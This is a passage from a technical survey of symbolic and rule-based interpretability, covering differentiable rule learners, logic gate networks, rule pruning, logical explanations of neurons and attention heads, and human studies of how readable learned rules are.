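If zⱼ is 0, the factor is 1 and the literal has no effect. If zⱼ is 1, a false literal makes the whole product 0, as in a logical "and". Because the formula is differentiable, Phua could train the network on prediction errors without supplying the correct clauses. Rounding the values at the end gives an ordinary logical rule.

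Writing a rule took under 12 milliseconds, even with 512 columns. On 14 standard data sets, however, the rules averaged only 69.7% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for the best method trained on each data set, 79.8% for decision trees and 75.5% for the rule learner RIPPER. The trained methods learned from only a fifth of each data set, so they would probably do better with more data.

Neural Rule Inducer scored 68.0% on a diabetes data set, slightly ahead of all eight other methods. Its rule is easy to read and predicts diabetes if a patient's glucose and age are both above the median. However, the score is only slightly better than always guessing the more common answer, which would apparently score about 65%.

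Phua also tested whether the network could recover the exact rule behind artificial data with 12 columns:

| Clauses in the true rule | One literal per clause | Three literals per clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 81.7% |
| 4 | 34.2% | 24.0% |

Predictions were still 85 to 100% accurate, so the network often found a wrong rule that gave mostly right answers. With 30% of labels flipped, the network was 87.4% accurate, while RIPPER and a decision tree scored about 70%. With no labels flipped, both were more accurate than the network.

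The model works with true-or-false columns and can't yet learn rules about relations, so another program would have to supply a column such as "has a short closed car".

### Networks made entirely of logic gates

Logic gate networks apply logic to images on a much larger scale. Each node takes two true-or-false inputs and computes one of the 16 possible functions of them, such as "and", "or" or "exactly one". There are 16 because two inputs have four combinations, and a function can output true or false for each.

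During training, every gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 functions, with "and" replaced by multiplication and the others by similar formulas. This makes gradient descent possible, much as ∂ILP's weights do for pairs of clauses. After training, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight. The finished network has no weights, so it runs very fast on suitable hardware.

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) tested networks of logic gates on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The inputs were statements such as "the red value of this pixel is above 0.5". A network with 48,000 gates classified 51.3% of the images correctly, and one with 5.12 million reached 62.1%.

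*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) arranged the gates in small trees and applied each tree across the whole image, as convolutional neural networks do with their filters. This raised accuracy to about 86%, with about 61 million gates.

Later work has tried to use fewer gates or make better use of them. *LILogic Net* (2025) also learns which inputs to connect to each gate. With 8,000 gates, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.1% to 52.3%, slightly above the accuracy the 2022 network reached with six times as many gates.

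Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* that adding more trees brings little benefit because many of them compute nearly the same thing. When they widened the first layer from 128 to 512 trees, the average difference between trees, measured by comparing their gates' outputs, fell from 3.05 to 1.86. They added a circuit of logic gates that selects a group of gates for each image. In networks of equal width, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.6% to 70.3%. These networks were smaller than the largest one from 2024, so the results are not directly comparable. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the new network reached only 13.4%. They acknowledge that logic gate networks are still less accurate than ordinary neural networks and remain difficult to build at the scale of large language models.

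Formally, every gate in these networks computes a symbolic feature, because one could write its output as a logical expression over named pixel values. That expression would be perfectly faithful but far too long to read. In the 2024 network, each tree has seven gates and combines eight inputs into one output. After four layers of these trees, a single output can depend on 8⁴ = 4,096 input values. The network then counts the true outputs in each class's group and chooses the class with the highest count.

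Someone who inspects a gate can see that it computes "A and not B", but can't tell from this whether the gate helps detect wheels or fur, or why the network classified a truck as a car. The Tsetlin embeddings also became harder to read as they grew.

### Models short enough to read

Some rule learners are designed to keep the finished model small. FOLD-R++ learns rules with exceptions from tables of numbers and categories, and its successor FOLD-SE is designed to keep the number of rules low even on large data sets. An exception can replace many narrow rules. For example, "a train is eastbound if it has a short closed car, unless it carries a barrel" is shorter than separate rules for every permitted load. However, exceptions can have exceptions of their own, so a model with few rules can still be hard to read.

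A short model can also be much less accurate. AMIE's default settings exclude rules that contain names, have more than two literals in the body, or make 100 or fewer correct predictions, so it learned only 224 rules from the 1.1 million facts in YAGO3-10. According to *Anytime bottom-up rule learning*, these rules had an MRR of 0.375, compared with 0.561 for 738,000 AnyBURL rules.

Another option is to learn many rules and then discard most of them. Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026), in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, point out that no expert could realistically review the millions of rules that such learners often produce. They ran AnyBURL for an hour on several graphs and kept the rules with the most correct predictions on the training data. The most striking results came from WN18RR, a graph with about 87,000 training facts about how English words are related:

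| Rules | MRR on WN18RR |
|---|---|
| All, about 70,000 | 0.496 |
| Best 1%, about 700 | 0.483 |
| Best 64 | 0.418 |
| First 64, from stopping AnyBURL early | 0.131 |

The best 64 rules achieved 84% of the full score, so most of the 70,000 rules contributed very little. But the choice of rules matters a great deal. When Eiter and colleagues kept only the 1% with the highest confidence under AMIE's measure, the MRR fell to 0.058. Those rules were usually right when they applied, but they could find the correct answer to only 6% of the questions.

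Small sets of rules did less well on graphs with more varied facts. FB15k-237 has 237 relations, while WN18RR has 11. On FB15k-237, the best 5,338 rules scored 0.200, compared with 0.332 for the full set. Rules about birthplaces can't answer questions about film directors, so Eiter and colleagues also tried giving each relation a share of the rules based on how often it occurred in a separate set of facts. This raised the score to 0.258, but more than 5,000 rules are still too many for most people to read.

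WN18RR is the largest of these tasks on which a symbolic learner came close to producing a rule set that was both competitive and short enough to read. Most standard embedding models score between 0.45 and 0.48 on it. The set of 700 rules matches them but would take a long time to review, while the set of 64 can be read in one sitting but scores slightly lower. On larger graphs, the rule sets that matched neural models contained hundreds of thousands or millions of rules.

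## Describing a neural network's internal features with rules

On the largest tasks so far, the rule sets that matched neural networks were too long to read. Another option is to keep the network and use logic to describe the features inside it. The learning task stays much the same, but the labels come from the network's activations. An input is a positive example if the feature is active on it and a negative example otherwise.

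### Formulas for single neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for the logical formula that best matches where a neuron in an image classifier is active. An earlier method gave each neuron one label, such as "dog". Mu and Andreas combined labels with AND, OR and NOT. They used images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,105 concepts, such as objects, parts and colours.

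They counted a neuron as active wherever its value was among the highest 0.5% of its values across all the pictures. The score of a formula is its intersection over union (IoU) with the neuron:

IoU = (pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (pixels where the neuron is active or the formula is true)

A perfect match scores 1. One neuron, unit 483, received the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". To see how such a formula can win, suppose the neuron is active on pixels 1 to 4 of a tiny picture, "water" is true of pixels 1, 2, 5 and 6, "river" of 3 and 7, and "blue" of 5 and 7:

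| Formula | True of pixels | Both | Either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| water OR river | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |

Beam search builds the formulas. It starts with the best single concepts, adds one concept at a time, and keeps the ten best formulas at each length.

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a small network trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. For unit 106, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. This label was misleading, because a ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and covered many kinds of sports ground, including baseball fields and tennis courts but not football fields. Even with the longer formula, only 17% of the pixels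 where the formula is true or the neuron is active meet both conditions, so most of the neuron's behaviour remains unexplained.

When Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand, they judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. The formula for a meaningful neuron can still be hard to understand because the search, like an ILP system, can only use the concepts it is given. One neuron detects vertical rails, but the pictures have no label for rails, so its formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

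The formulas also describe only a neuron's highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extended the method by dividing a neuron's activations into several ranges and finding a formula for each.

Beam search can also miss the best formula. With 1,105 concepts, there are about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts, and the best one may extend a shorter formula that scores poorly. Suppose a neuron is active on pixels 1, 2 and 3, and concept A is true of pixels 1, 2 and 4, B of 1, 3, 5 and 6, and C of 1, 2, 5 and 6. The best formula with three concepts is "(B AND NOT C) OR A", which scores 3/4, but its first part, "B AND NOT C", scores only 1/3. A search that kept one formula at each length would keep A, then "A AND C", and never score above 2/3.

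La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, presented an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring formula without testing every one. It estimates the highest score that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and skips the partial formula if that score is too low. They found that 10 to 40% of the earlier explanations were not optimal when concepts overlapped. The guarantee covers only the overlap score, and they have applied the algorithm only to convolutional networks.

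### Turning a whole layer into symbols

Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, describe all the neurons in a network's last hidden layer together. They replace each activation with "on" if it is above a threshold and "off" otherwise, and do the same for the weights connecting the neurons to each class. Each image and each class then has a pattern of on and off symbols, and an image is assigned the class whose pattern is most similar to its own.

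They tested this on 24 image classifiers with 1,024 to 4,096 neurons in the last hidden layer. The table shows how often the result agreed with the network's own answer on 100,000 images, before and after they replaced the numbers with symbols:

| Network | With the original numbers | With on and off symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152V2 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| VGG16 | 94.5% | 55.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 94.4% | 75.8% |
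| EfficientNet-B7 | 98.5% | 95.7% |

The first two networks use the ReLU activation function, which never outputs a negative number. Hirth and Hanika suggest that this makes it hard to find a threshold at which "off" means something. They therefore trained other networks to recognise 131 kinds of fruit and vegetable, using an activation function whose values range from −1 to 1 and a last hidden layer of only 16 neurons. With a threshold of zero, the symbols worked much better, and decision trees built from them agreed with the networks on 88 to 99% of images.

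Such a tree is a set of rules about neurons, so a reader still needs to know what "neuron 13 is off" means. Hirth and Hanika added background knowledge about the colour, shape and botanical family of each fruit and searched for links between these properties and the neurons. According to one rule, neuron 13 is off for fruits that are not brown, stained, orange or star-shaped. According to another, a fruit is orange if neurons 9, 13 and 14 are all off, but this rule has a confidence of only 54%. Neuron 13 can therefore be off whether or not a fruit is orange, so it has no simple meaning in terms of colour.

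The number of possible descriptions also grows quickly with the number of neurons. Hirth and Hanika counted the distinct combinations of symbols that some set of fruits has in common, and found more than 126,000 with 16 neurons and at least about 3.5 million with 32.

### Compiling a small network into rules

Rules can also describe a network's outputs without referring to its neurons. *From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) does this for two small clinical classifiers, one for breast cancer and one for diabetes. Its pipeline trains a decision tree to imitate each network, turns each path through the tree into a rule, and compiles the rules into a second network that computes only those rules. It then scores each rule by its average contribution to the predictions and discards those that contribute little.

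| Model | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94% accurate | 77% accurate |
| All extracted rules | 14 rules, 89% | 31 rules, 72% |
| Selected rules | 4 rules, 92% | 8 rules, 73% |

The selected rules are short enough to read, averaging six conditions each for breast cancer and 7.5 for diabetes. Their accuracy is similar to the network's, but that doesn't make them a good description of it, because the two may be wrong about different patients. With two classes, the breast cancer rules and the network could disagree on 2 to 14% of cases, and the diabetes rules and the network on 4 to 50%. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity as the share of cases on which the decision tree and the network agree, but they don't report it. The evidence is better for replacing the network with the rules than for using the rules to describe it.

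*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that makes the network itself easier to translate into rules. The method trains a network whose inputs are named concepts and penalizes it for using many of them. If the network gives concept j a share αⱼ of the total importance, the penalty is proportional to −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ, which is zero when one concept has all the importance.

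After training, a program drops the unimportant concepts and lists the network's answer for each combination of the remaining concepts that occurs in the data. It joins the combinations for which the answer is "yes" into a formula and simplifies it. For example, "(person AND nose) OR (NOT person AND nose)" becomes "nose". The method can't describe an existing network because the penalty has to be part of the training. It also rounds each concept to true or false, so two inputs that the network treats differently can count as the same combination.

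### How an attention head becomes a set of rules

Language models are transformers, which represent text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own vector. Components called attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the current token's vector. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) developed a way to describe what a head does as rules about SAE features.

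If xᵢ is the vector of token i, the head's output at token t is:

yₜ = Σᵢ aₜ,ᵢ W_V xᵢ, where aₜ,ᵢ is proportional to exp(xₜᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xᵢ)

The sum runs over all tokens up to t. The three W matrices contain the head's learned weights, and the attention weights aₜ,ᵢ add up to 1. An SAE rewrites each input vector as a sum of features, xᵢ ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(xᵢ) dⱼ, where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and fⱼ(xᵢ) is how active it is. A second SAE finds features in the head's output. Replacing xᵢ with its sum of features turns the head into a large number of interactions between features, each with two kinds of score:

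- **Attention score:** d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k shows how strongly a feature q at the current token directs attention to a token with feature k. Here q is the query feature and k the key feature.
- **Value score:** d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u shows how much feature k then raises or lowers the output feature with direction u.

For example, one output feature in the language model GPT-2 small is active at the end of web addresses. Its query feature is "com" and its key feature is "://", but the word "twitter" suppresses it. Friedman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rule, which this feature can illustrate:

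1. A **skip-gram rule** says that a key followed later by a query activates the output feature, as in "[://] … [com]". Other words may come between them.
2. An **absence rule** says that a different key, called a distractor, suppresses the feature. Here the distractor is "twitter".
3. A **counting rule** depends on how often a key occurs, or on whether one key occurs more often than another.

The absence rule works mainly by diverting attention. Suppose that at "com" the total attention score is 2 for "://", 3 for "twitter" and 0 for each of two other tokens, and that the value scores are 1, −0.1 and 0. These invented numbers give:

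| Tokens before "com" | Attention to "://" | Value of the output feature |
|---|---|---|
| "://" and two others | 79% | 0.79 |
| The same, plus "twitter" | 25% | 0.18 |
| The same, plus "twitter" and a second "://" | 40% in total | 0.35 |

"Twitter" has only a slightly negative value score, but it takes most of the attention away from "://". The last row shows how the same process can produce counting. If the output feature needed a value of at least 0.3 to activate, two "://" would be needed to overcome "twitter".

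A person who labels the feature by looking at texts on which it is highly active can easily miss an absence rule. Such texts would contain many web addresses, and the person would have to notice that few of them were Twitter addresses.

### Choosing and testing the rules

The input SAE has 24,576 features, which form about 604 million pairs of query and key. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues first keep the 100 keys with the highest value scores. For each of these keys, they keep the 100 queries with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs. They then rank the pairs in one of two ways:

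- The weight-based method multiplies the attention score by the value score. It needs no text.
- The gradient-based method gives each pair an adjustable strength, starting at 1, and calculates how much the output feature would respond to a small change in that strength. It averages the result over some training texts.

The final description joins the best pairs with "or", so it predicts that the output feature is active if any of the pairs occurs in the text. For one feature in the first layer, a single pair, "[If] … [then]", explains most of the behaviour. Another feature, which is active in texts about cars, needs a longer list, with keys such as "vehicle" and "truck" and queries such as "cruise" and "seat".

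Friedman and colleagues tested the rules on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. They trained an SAE on the output of each head and sampled 100 features per head. The rules had to distinguish the texts on which a feature was most active from random texts on which it was inactive. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. The gradient-based ranking found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but also produced more false positives. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less well.

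The test was fairly easy because a random text seldom resembles the texts that activate a feature, so even a rule that is much too broad can do well. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that the test ignores moderately active cases. A harder test would use near misses, which Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend for testing SAE labels. For example, it could include web addresses with and without "twitter".

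A hundred rules for one feature are also a lot to read. Each head's SAE has 2,048 features, so describing every feature of all 144 heads this way would take about 29 million rules, several times as many as in AnyBURL's largest rule set. These rules would still not cover the model's other layers, which process each token separately.

### How common absence rules are

The paper gives several figures for absence rules that seem to conflict, but they measure different things:

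| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Over a quarter | The share of features in the first layer that have an absence rule |
| Over a third | The share of skip-gram features with at least one distractor, apparently also in the first layer |
| A majority | The share of skip-gram features with a distractor across all layers, which is higher in later layers |
| 5 to 25% | The share of texts containing a skip-gram pattern that also contain its distractor |

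The first two figures may differ because one counts all features and the other only those with a skip-gram rule. All three shares are rough estimates based on the network's weights. Friedman and colleagues took only the strongest query-key pair for each output feature, then checked whether any other key had a higher attention score with that query and a negative value score. This shows that a distractor could suppress the feature, but not that the two often occur together.

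The last figure shows how often distractors appear in texts that match a skip-gram rule. If a distractor appears in 10% of these texts, a description without the absence rule will often be right in the other 90%, so it can score well on ordinary text and still misdescribe what the head computes.

Friedman and colleagues report only a few examples of counting rules. In one, a feature in the first layer tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times.

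### Words bound to roles

Like a table of separate columns, a sum of SAE features can lose information about how things are related. For example, the features "actor", "see" and "chef" don't show who sees whom.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that language models solve this problem by binding each word, called a filler, to a role such as subject or object. Each filler and role has its own vector, and the tensor product ⊗ combines the two into a table of all the products of their entries. The whole sentence is the sum of these tables:

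actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object

As a small example that leaves out the verb, let "actor" and "subject" both be (1, 0), and let "chef" and "object" both be (0, 1). With "actor" as subject and "chef" as object, the table has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the two words gives a different table, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the first table by the subject vector returns (1, 0), which is "actor". The representation therefore keeps the link between a word and its role that a shared variable provides in a clause.

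To test the idea, Zhang and McCoy trained an encoder that builds such a sum and converts it into an approximation of a model's vector for the sentence. They used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The encoder captured over 90% of the variation in the vectors of three models designed to produce sentence vectors, and over 60% for three ordinary language models. The largest model tested, GPT-OSS-20B, has about 20 billion parameters.

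They also used the encoder to construct SAEs with one feature for each combination of word and role, such as "actor as subject". In the three language models, a feature was more active on a sentence containing its combination than on one without it in about 95 to 99.9% of comparisons. The figure was 94 to 98% for the features of a standard SAE, which was not given the combinations in advance.

With only one sentence pattern, a model could also store "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as two unrelated directions. Zhang and McCoy therefore left some combinations of word and role out of the encoder's training. The encoder still approximated sentences that contained them, which supports the view that the roles share their word vectors. But Zhang and McCoy chose the words and roles themselves and left sentences with more varied structure to future work. Their result shows that large models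 can represent a simple sentence this way, but it doesn't provide rules for how the models use the representation.

### Errors that come from the SAE

The attention rules can be no better than the SAE features they use. An SAE never reproduces its input perfectly, and Friedman and colleagues leave the part it fails to reproduce out of their analysis. If the head responds to something in that part, the rules will not include it. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the SAE's features may be one reason the rules fit later layers less well.

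Feature names can also be wrong. In the first layer, Friedman and colleagues can name an input feature after the tokens that activate it most. If the feature they call "twitter" were also active on "facebook", the rule would still correctly describe the features, but a reader would expect the wrong result for a Facebook address. Naming is harder in later layers, where a feature can depend on the whole text.

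The feature that the rules are meant to explain can also be flawed. If the second SAE finds a feature that does not affect the model's later computation, even a perfect rule for it would explain nothing about the model's behaviour. Researchers disagree about how useful SAE features are.

Mu and Andreas avoid these problems by describing neurons directly, though a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Zhang and McCoy wrote the sentences, so they can avoid the problems by specifying the words and roles.

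### From prediction to cause

A rule can predict when a feature is active without describing what activates it. Suppose a neuron responds to grass, and nearly all the grass in the test pictures is on sports pitches. The formula "pitch" would overlap well with the neuron's activity, even though the neuron responds to the grass. Pictures of a meadow and a sand pitch would reveal the mistake, because the neuron would respond only to the meadow.

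Friedman and colleagues' rules are stronger evidence than overlap alone because they come from the head's own weights. A high attention score means the pair increases attention, all else being equal. But other features of the same tokens can cancel this increase. For example, the head might respond to "If" and "then" only when they are close together, which the rule would not show.

Researchers can test whether a pattern activates a feature by changing the input. For features in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of the distractor to the beginning of texts that matched a skip-gram rule. The output feature became less active with each copy, as the absence rule predicts. Any extra word can draw some attention away from the key, so a comparison with neutral words would show how much of the effect is due to the distractor.

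Mu and Andreas changed images to alter the network's answer. One neuron that contributes to the answer "swimming hole" responds to water that is not blue. When they made the water in a picture blue, the answer changed to "grotto", as it did in other networks they had not analysed. In another test, they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, and the answer changed to "clean room", but only in the network whose neurons they had studied. These tests show that the formulas can help people predict a network's mistakes. But a change to the image affects many neurons at once, so it doesn't prove that this one neuron caused the new answer. Mu and Andreas also warn against treating their explanations as causal proof.

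Testing whether the model uses a feature requires changing something inside the model. Zhang and McCoy used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They gave the model prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which it had to continue with "actor". Copying the right activation from a run with "linguist" in place of "actor" moved the answer towards "linguist". They then repeated the test, changing only the part of the activation that, according to their encoder, binds the word to the subject role. The effects of the two methods across layers and positions had a correlation of over 0.999 in all three language models. This is good evidence that the part their encoder identifies affects the model's answers, at least for this kind of sentence.

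Alsowail and colleagues also measured the effect of removing parts of a model, but they removed rules from the compiled copy. When they removed one of the 14 breast cancer rules, the copy's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. The copy therefore depends heavily on that rule, but the original network might not use anything like it.

A similar internal test for the attention rules would block the attention from "com" to "twitter" and check whether the web-address feature becomes active again. Turning that feature on and off would then show whether it changes which word the model predicts next.

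## Testing whether features can be read, and comparing them with neural interpretability

Tests inside a network can show that a rule matches the network's computation, but not whether people can understand the rule. To test understanding, researchers have to give people the rule and measure what they can do with it.

### One test for both kinds of feature

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) adapts school reading comprehension tests to logic programs. It defines a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly, without seeing it again.

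Researchers score the labels of SAE features in a similar way, except that the reader is usually a language model. As Peng, Movva and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026), the model marks the texts in which the labelled concept is present, and the researchers compare these marks with the feature's activations. One procedure can therefore serve for both kinds of feature:

1. Choose features at random, so that the most readable ones don't stand in for the rest.
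2. Collect inputs that played no part in writing the descriptions. Some should have the feature, some should clearly lack it, and some should be near misses. For an SAE feature, decide in advance what level of activation counts as "on".
3. Give readers only the description and ask whether the feature holds for each input.
4. Score the answers against the feature's true values.
5. Give a second group of readers labelled examples instead of the description. The difference between the groups is what the description adds.

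The near misses matter because they can expose a wrong description. Suppose someone describes `short_closed` as "has a short car and a closed car", and there are 20 test trains. Eight have a short closed car, six are near misses with a short open car and a long closed car, and six have no short car. A reader who follows the description gets the near misses wrong and scores 70%. Without those six trains, the same reader would score 100%.

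A readable feature may still be useless, so researchers should also test whether features are faithful and useful. They can test faithfulness by changing the feature inside the model, as Zhang and McCoy did, and usefulness by giving the features to a classifier and comparing it with a simple method on the same data. They should also record how much reader time and computing each feature takes, because a method that works for ten features may be impractical for millions.

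### How well people read learned programs

In 1988, Donald Michie proposed a goal for such tests, which he called the "ultra-strong" criterion. A learning system meets it if people who study the system's hypothesis do better than people who study only the training data. Muggleton and colleagues say nobody had tried to demonstrate this before their experiments.

Their first experiment tested what makes a program readable. They gave 78 cognitive science students, all of whom had taken a course in Prolog, four programs about family relations. Each program called its target `p`, so the students had to work out the relation from the clauses. Some students saw familiar predicates such as `mother`, and others saw codes such as `q2`. Two of the four programs each student read used an invented predicate for "parent". The students answered seven questions about each program and proposed a meaningful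 name for `p`:

| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their average score (of 7) | Average score with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

The program for "ancestor" is short but recursive, defining an ancestor as a parent or a parent of an ancestor. Fewer than half of the students recognised it, so a program's length is a poor guide to how readable it is. Students who found the right name also answered more questions correctly, but this may only mean that good readers do well at both. Asking students to think of a name before they answered the questions didn't raise their scores.

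Invented predicates helped students less than expected from how much they shorten programs. They shorten the great-grandparent program most, and scores there were about 1.6 points higher with the invented predicate, but only among students who saw coded names and had not yet tried to name the program. If the predicate had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur in 9% of experiments (p = 0.09), which is above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance.

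The second experiment tested Michie's criterion with 43 other students. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the family tree as invented facts about chemistry, so that the grandparent relation became a rule about which reactions are exothermic. One group of 22 students saw only examples at first. Thirteen of them tried to write down the rule, and one succeeded. The group then answered seven questions, read the four clauses that the ILP system Metagol had learned, and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task and then went straight to Metagol's clauses. The averages leave out the student who had found the rule:

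| What the students had seen | Average score (of 7) |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 1.76 |
| Examples, then the learned rule | 5.24 |
| The learned rule, without studying the examples first | 4.33 |

The fairest comparison is between 1.76 and 4.33, because the students who scored 5.24 had already practised on one set of questions. The gain is still large, but part of it may come from students being more willing to answer. Five of the seven questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would have earned about 2.5 points, and students who scored 1.76 must have left many questions unanswered or misled themselves. Even with the correct rule, the students, who knew Prolog, got only 62 to 75% of the points.

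### When a correct rule does harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that explaining a correct rule can make people worse at a task. They first tested explanations of noughts and crosses on university students, German schoolchildren and online workers, and saw no consistent effect. The adults already knew the game, and the explanations overwhelmed the children.

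They then disguised the game. In the Island Game, players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning lines correspond exactly to those in noughts and crosses, but few people notice. An ILP system called MIPlain learned how the first player can win in one, two or three moves. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which is two territories on a winning line whose third territory is free:

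- **One move:** make a move that wins.
- **Two moves:** make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- **Three moves:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair, such that you can win in two moves once your opponent has broken it.

Each participant chose moves in 15 positions, practised on nine more, and then was tested on rotated and mirrored versions of the original 15. During practice, everyone learned which moves were right, and half also saw explanations based on MIPlain's rules, in English and with pictures. The main analysis covers 58 online workers with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

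For wins in two moves, the group with explanations ended up better than the group without (p = 0.028). For wins in one move, the groups did not differ. For wins in three moves, the groups started level, but the scores of the group with explanations fell (p = 0.005). The evidence for harm is therefore stronger than that for benefit, and only the harmful effect meets the threshold of p < 0.017 set by a common correction for testing three kinds of position at once.

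Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation does harm if a learner would have to consider too many possible rules. MIPlain builds clauses from four templates, each with three places for a predicate and two predicates to choose from, so there are 4 × 2³ = 32 possible clauses and 32ⁿ programs with n clauses. Ai and colleagues use participants' descriptions of their strategies to estimate the limit at two clauses for the online workers and four for a small group of students. Four clauses give about a million programs, while the seven clauses in the rule for three moves give about 34 billion.

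An explanation also helps only if applying it takes less effort than solving the problem without it. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by counting the symbols a person would have to go through. A board with nine territories counts as 10 symbols, one for each territory and one for the predicate that holds them. The two-move rule saves effort because the player counts pairs instead of looking ahead through the opponent's replies. The one-move rule saves no effort, since anyone would look for a winning move anyway.

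The explanation fits the results, but Ai and colleagues derived the limits from participants in the same experiments. A fair test would fix the limits first and then predict the outcome for a different game. The smaller student sample can't confirm the results either, because only two students were left in the comparison group.

If long rules do harm because people take in only part of them, breaking the lesson into parts should help. Muggleton and Schmid (2022) report in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* that people understood concepts better when they learned them in order of increasing complexity. Some participants also rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones.

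Writing the explanations is also a bottleneck, because experts in the earlier trials had to design templates for each new subject to turn clauses into English. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether language models could do this and concluded that the models' explanations are not yet good enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a way to choose the most informative examples.

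### Describing SAE features automatically

No one has run a comparable experiment with human readers on large sets of SAE features, partly because there are so many features to read. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses an SAE that Anthropic researchers trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It has 34 million features, of which only about 100 are active at a time. At five minutes per feature, about as long as the students needed for their first program, one person would need around 1,400 years of full-time work to go through them all.

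Language models do most of the labelling, usually by summarising what the texts that activate a feature most strongly have in common. Just under half of Claude's features seemed interpretable by this method, but Chalmers points out that Claude itself did the interpreting. The labels can also be too narrow, as with the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, which sometimes responds to other bridges.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, tried to get descriptions without collecting example texts. Their method adds a feature's direction to the activations h at a few positions in a fixed prompt:

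h′ = h + α n̄ v̂

Here v̂ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, n̄ is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α sets the strength. The model's later layers then turn the altered activations into a description. Meng and colleagues trained these layers on 12,000 to 48,000 features that already had descriptions.

They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model on features left out of the training. A language model judged whether each new description agreed with the existing one. These are the results for 1,000 features with especially clear descriptions, after training on 12,000 others:

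| Model | Earliest layer tested | Latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| 4 billion parameters | 35.2% | 10.0% |
| 27 billion parameters | 49.2% | 20.2% |

Training on 48,000 features raised the best result to 56.1%. After this training, describing a feature takes only one short prompt and therefore little compute. The method also works on SAEs it was not trained on and, with an added linear layer, on features from another model.

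The scores compare one description with another, so they don't measure legibility in the sense of the test above. Meng and colleagues criticise the existing descriptions as superficial because they come from example texts, yet the new method learns to reproduce them. A score of 100% would mean only that it had matched them. The test set also leaves out features with vague existing descriptions, and those features are probably harder to describe. A better test would ask readers to predict a feature's activations from its new description.

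The question underlying this method is which internal representations are verbalizable, meaning that a model can put them into words. According to Meng and colleagues, Jack Lindsey found in 2025 that language models can name a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations, but not reliably, and the result depends on how the researchers ask. Later teams got better results by training models for the task, but training also creates the risk that a fluent description reflects what descriptions usually look like instead of what the inserted direction does.

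### Near misses for "reasoning" features

Several groups have claimed to find SAE features for reasoning. They compared texts with and without step-by-step reasoning and picked the features whose activation differed most. But words such as "wait" and "therefore" are also more common in reasoning texts, so the activation of a feature for one of these words would differ just as much.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, put such features through a series of near misses. They used 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, with the 100 most promising features in each:

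1. They found the words and short phrases that activated a feature most.
2. They inserted a few of these into texts without any reasoning, for instance by adding three words at the beginning. In the various combinations, 45 to 90% of the features became active.
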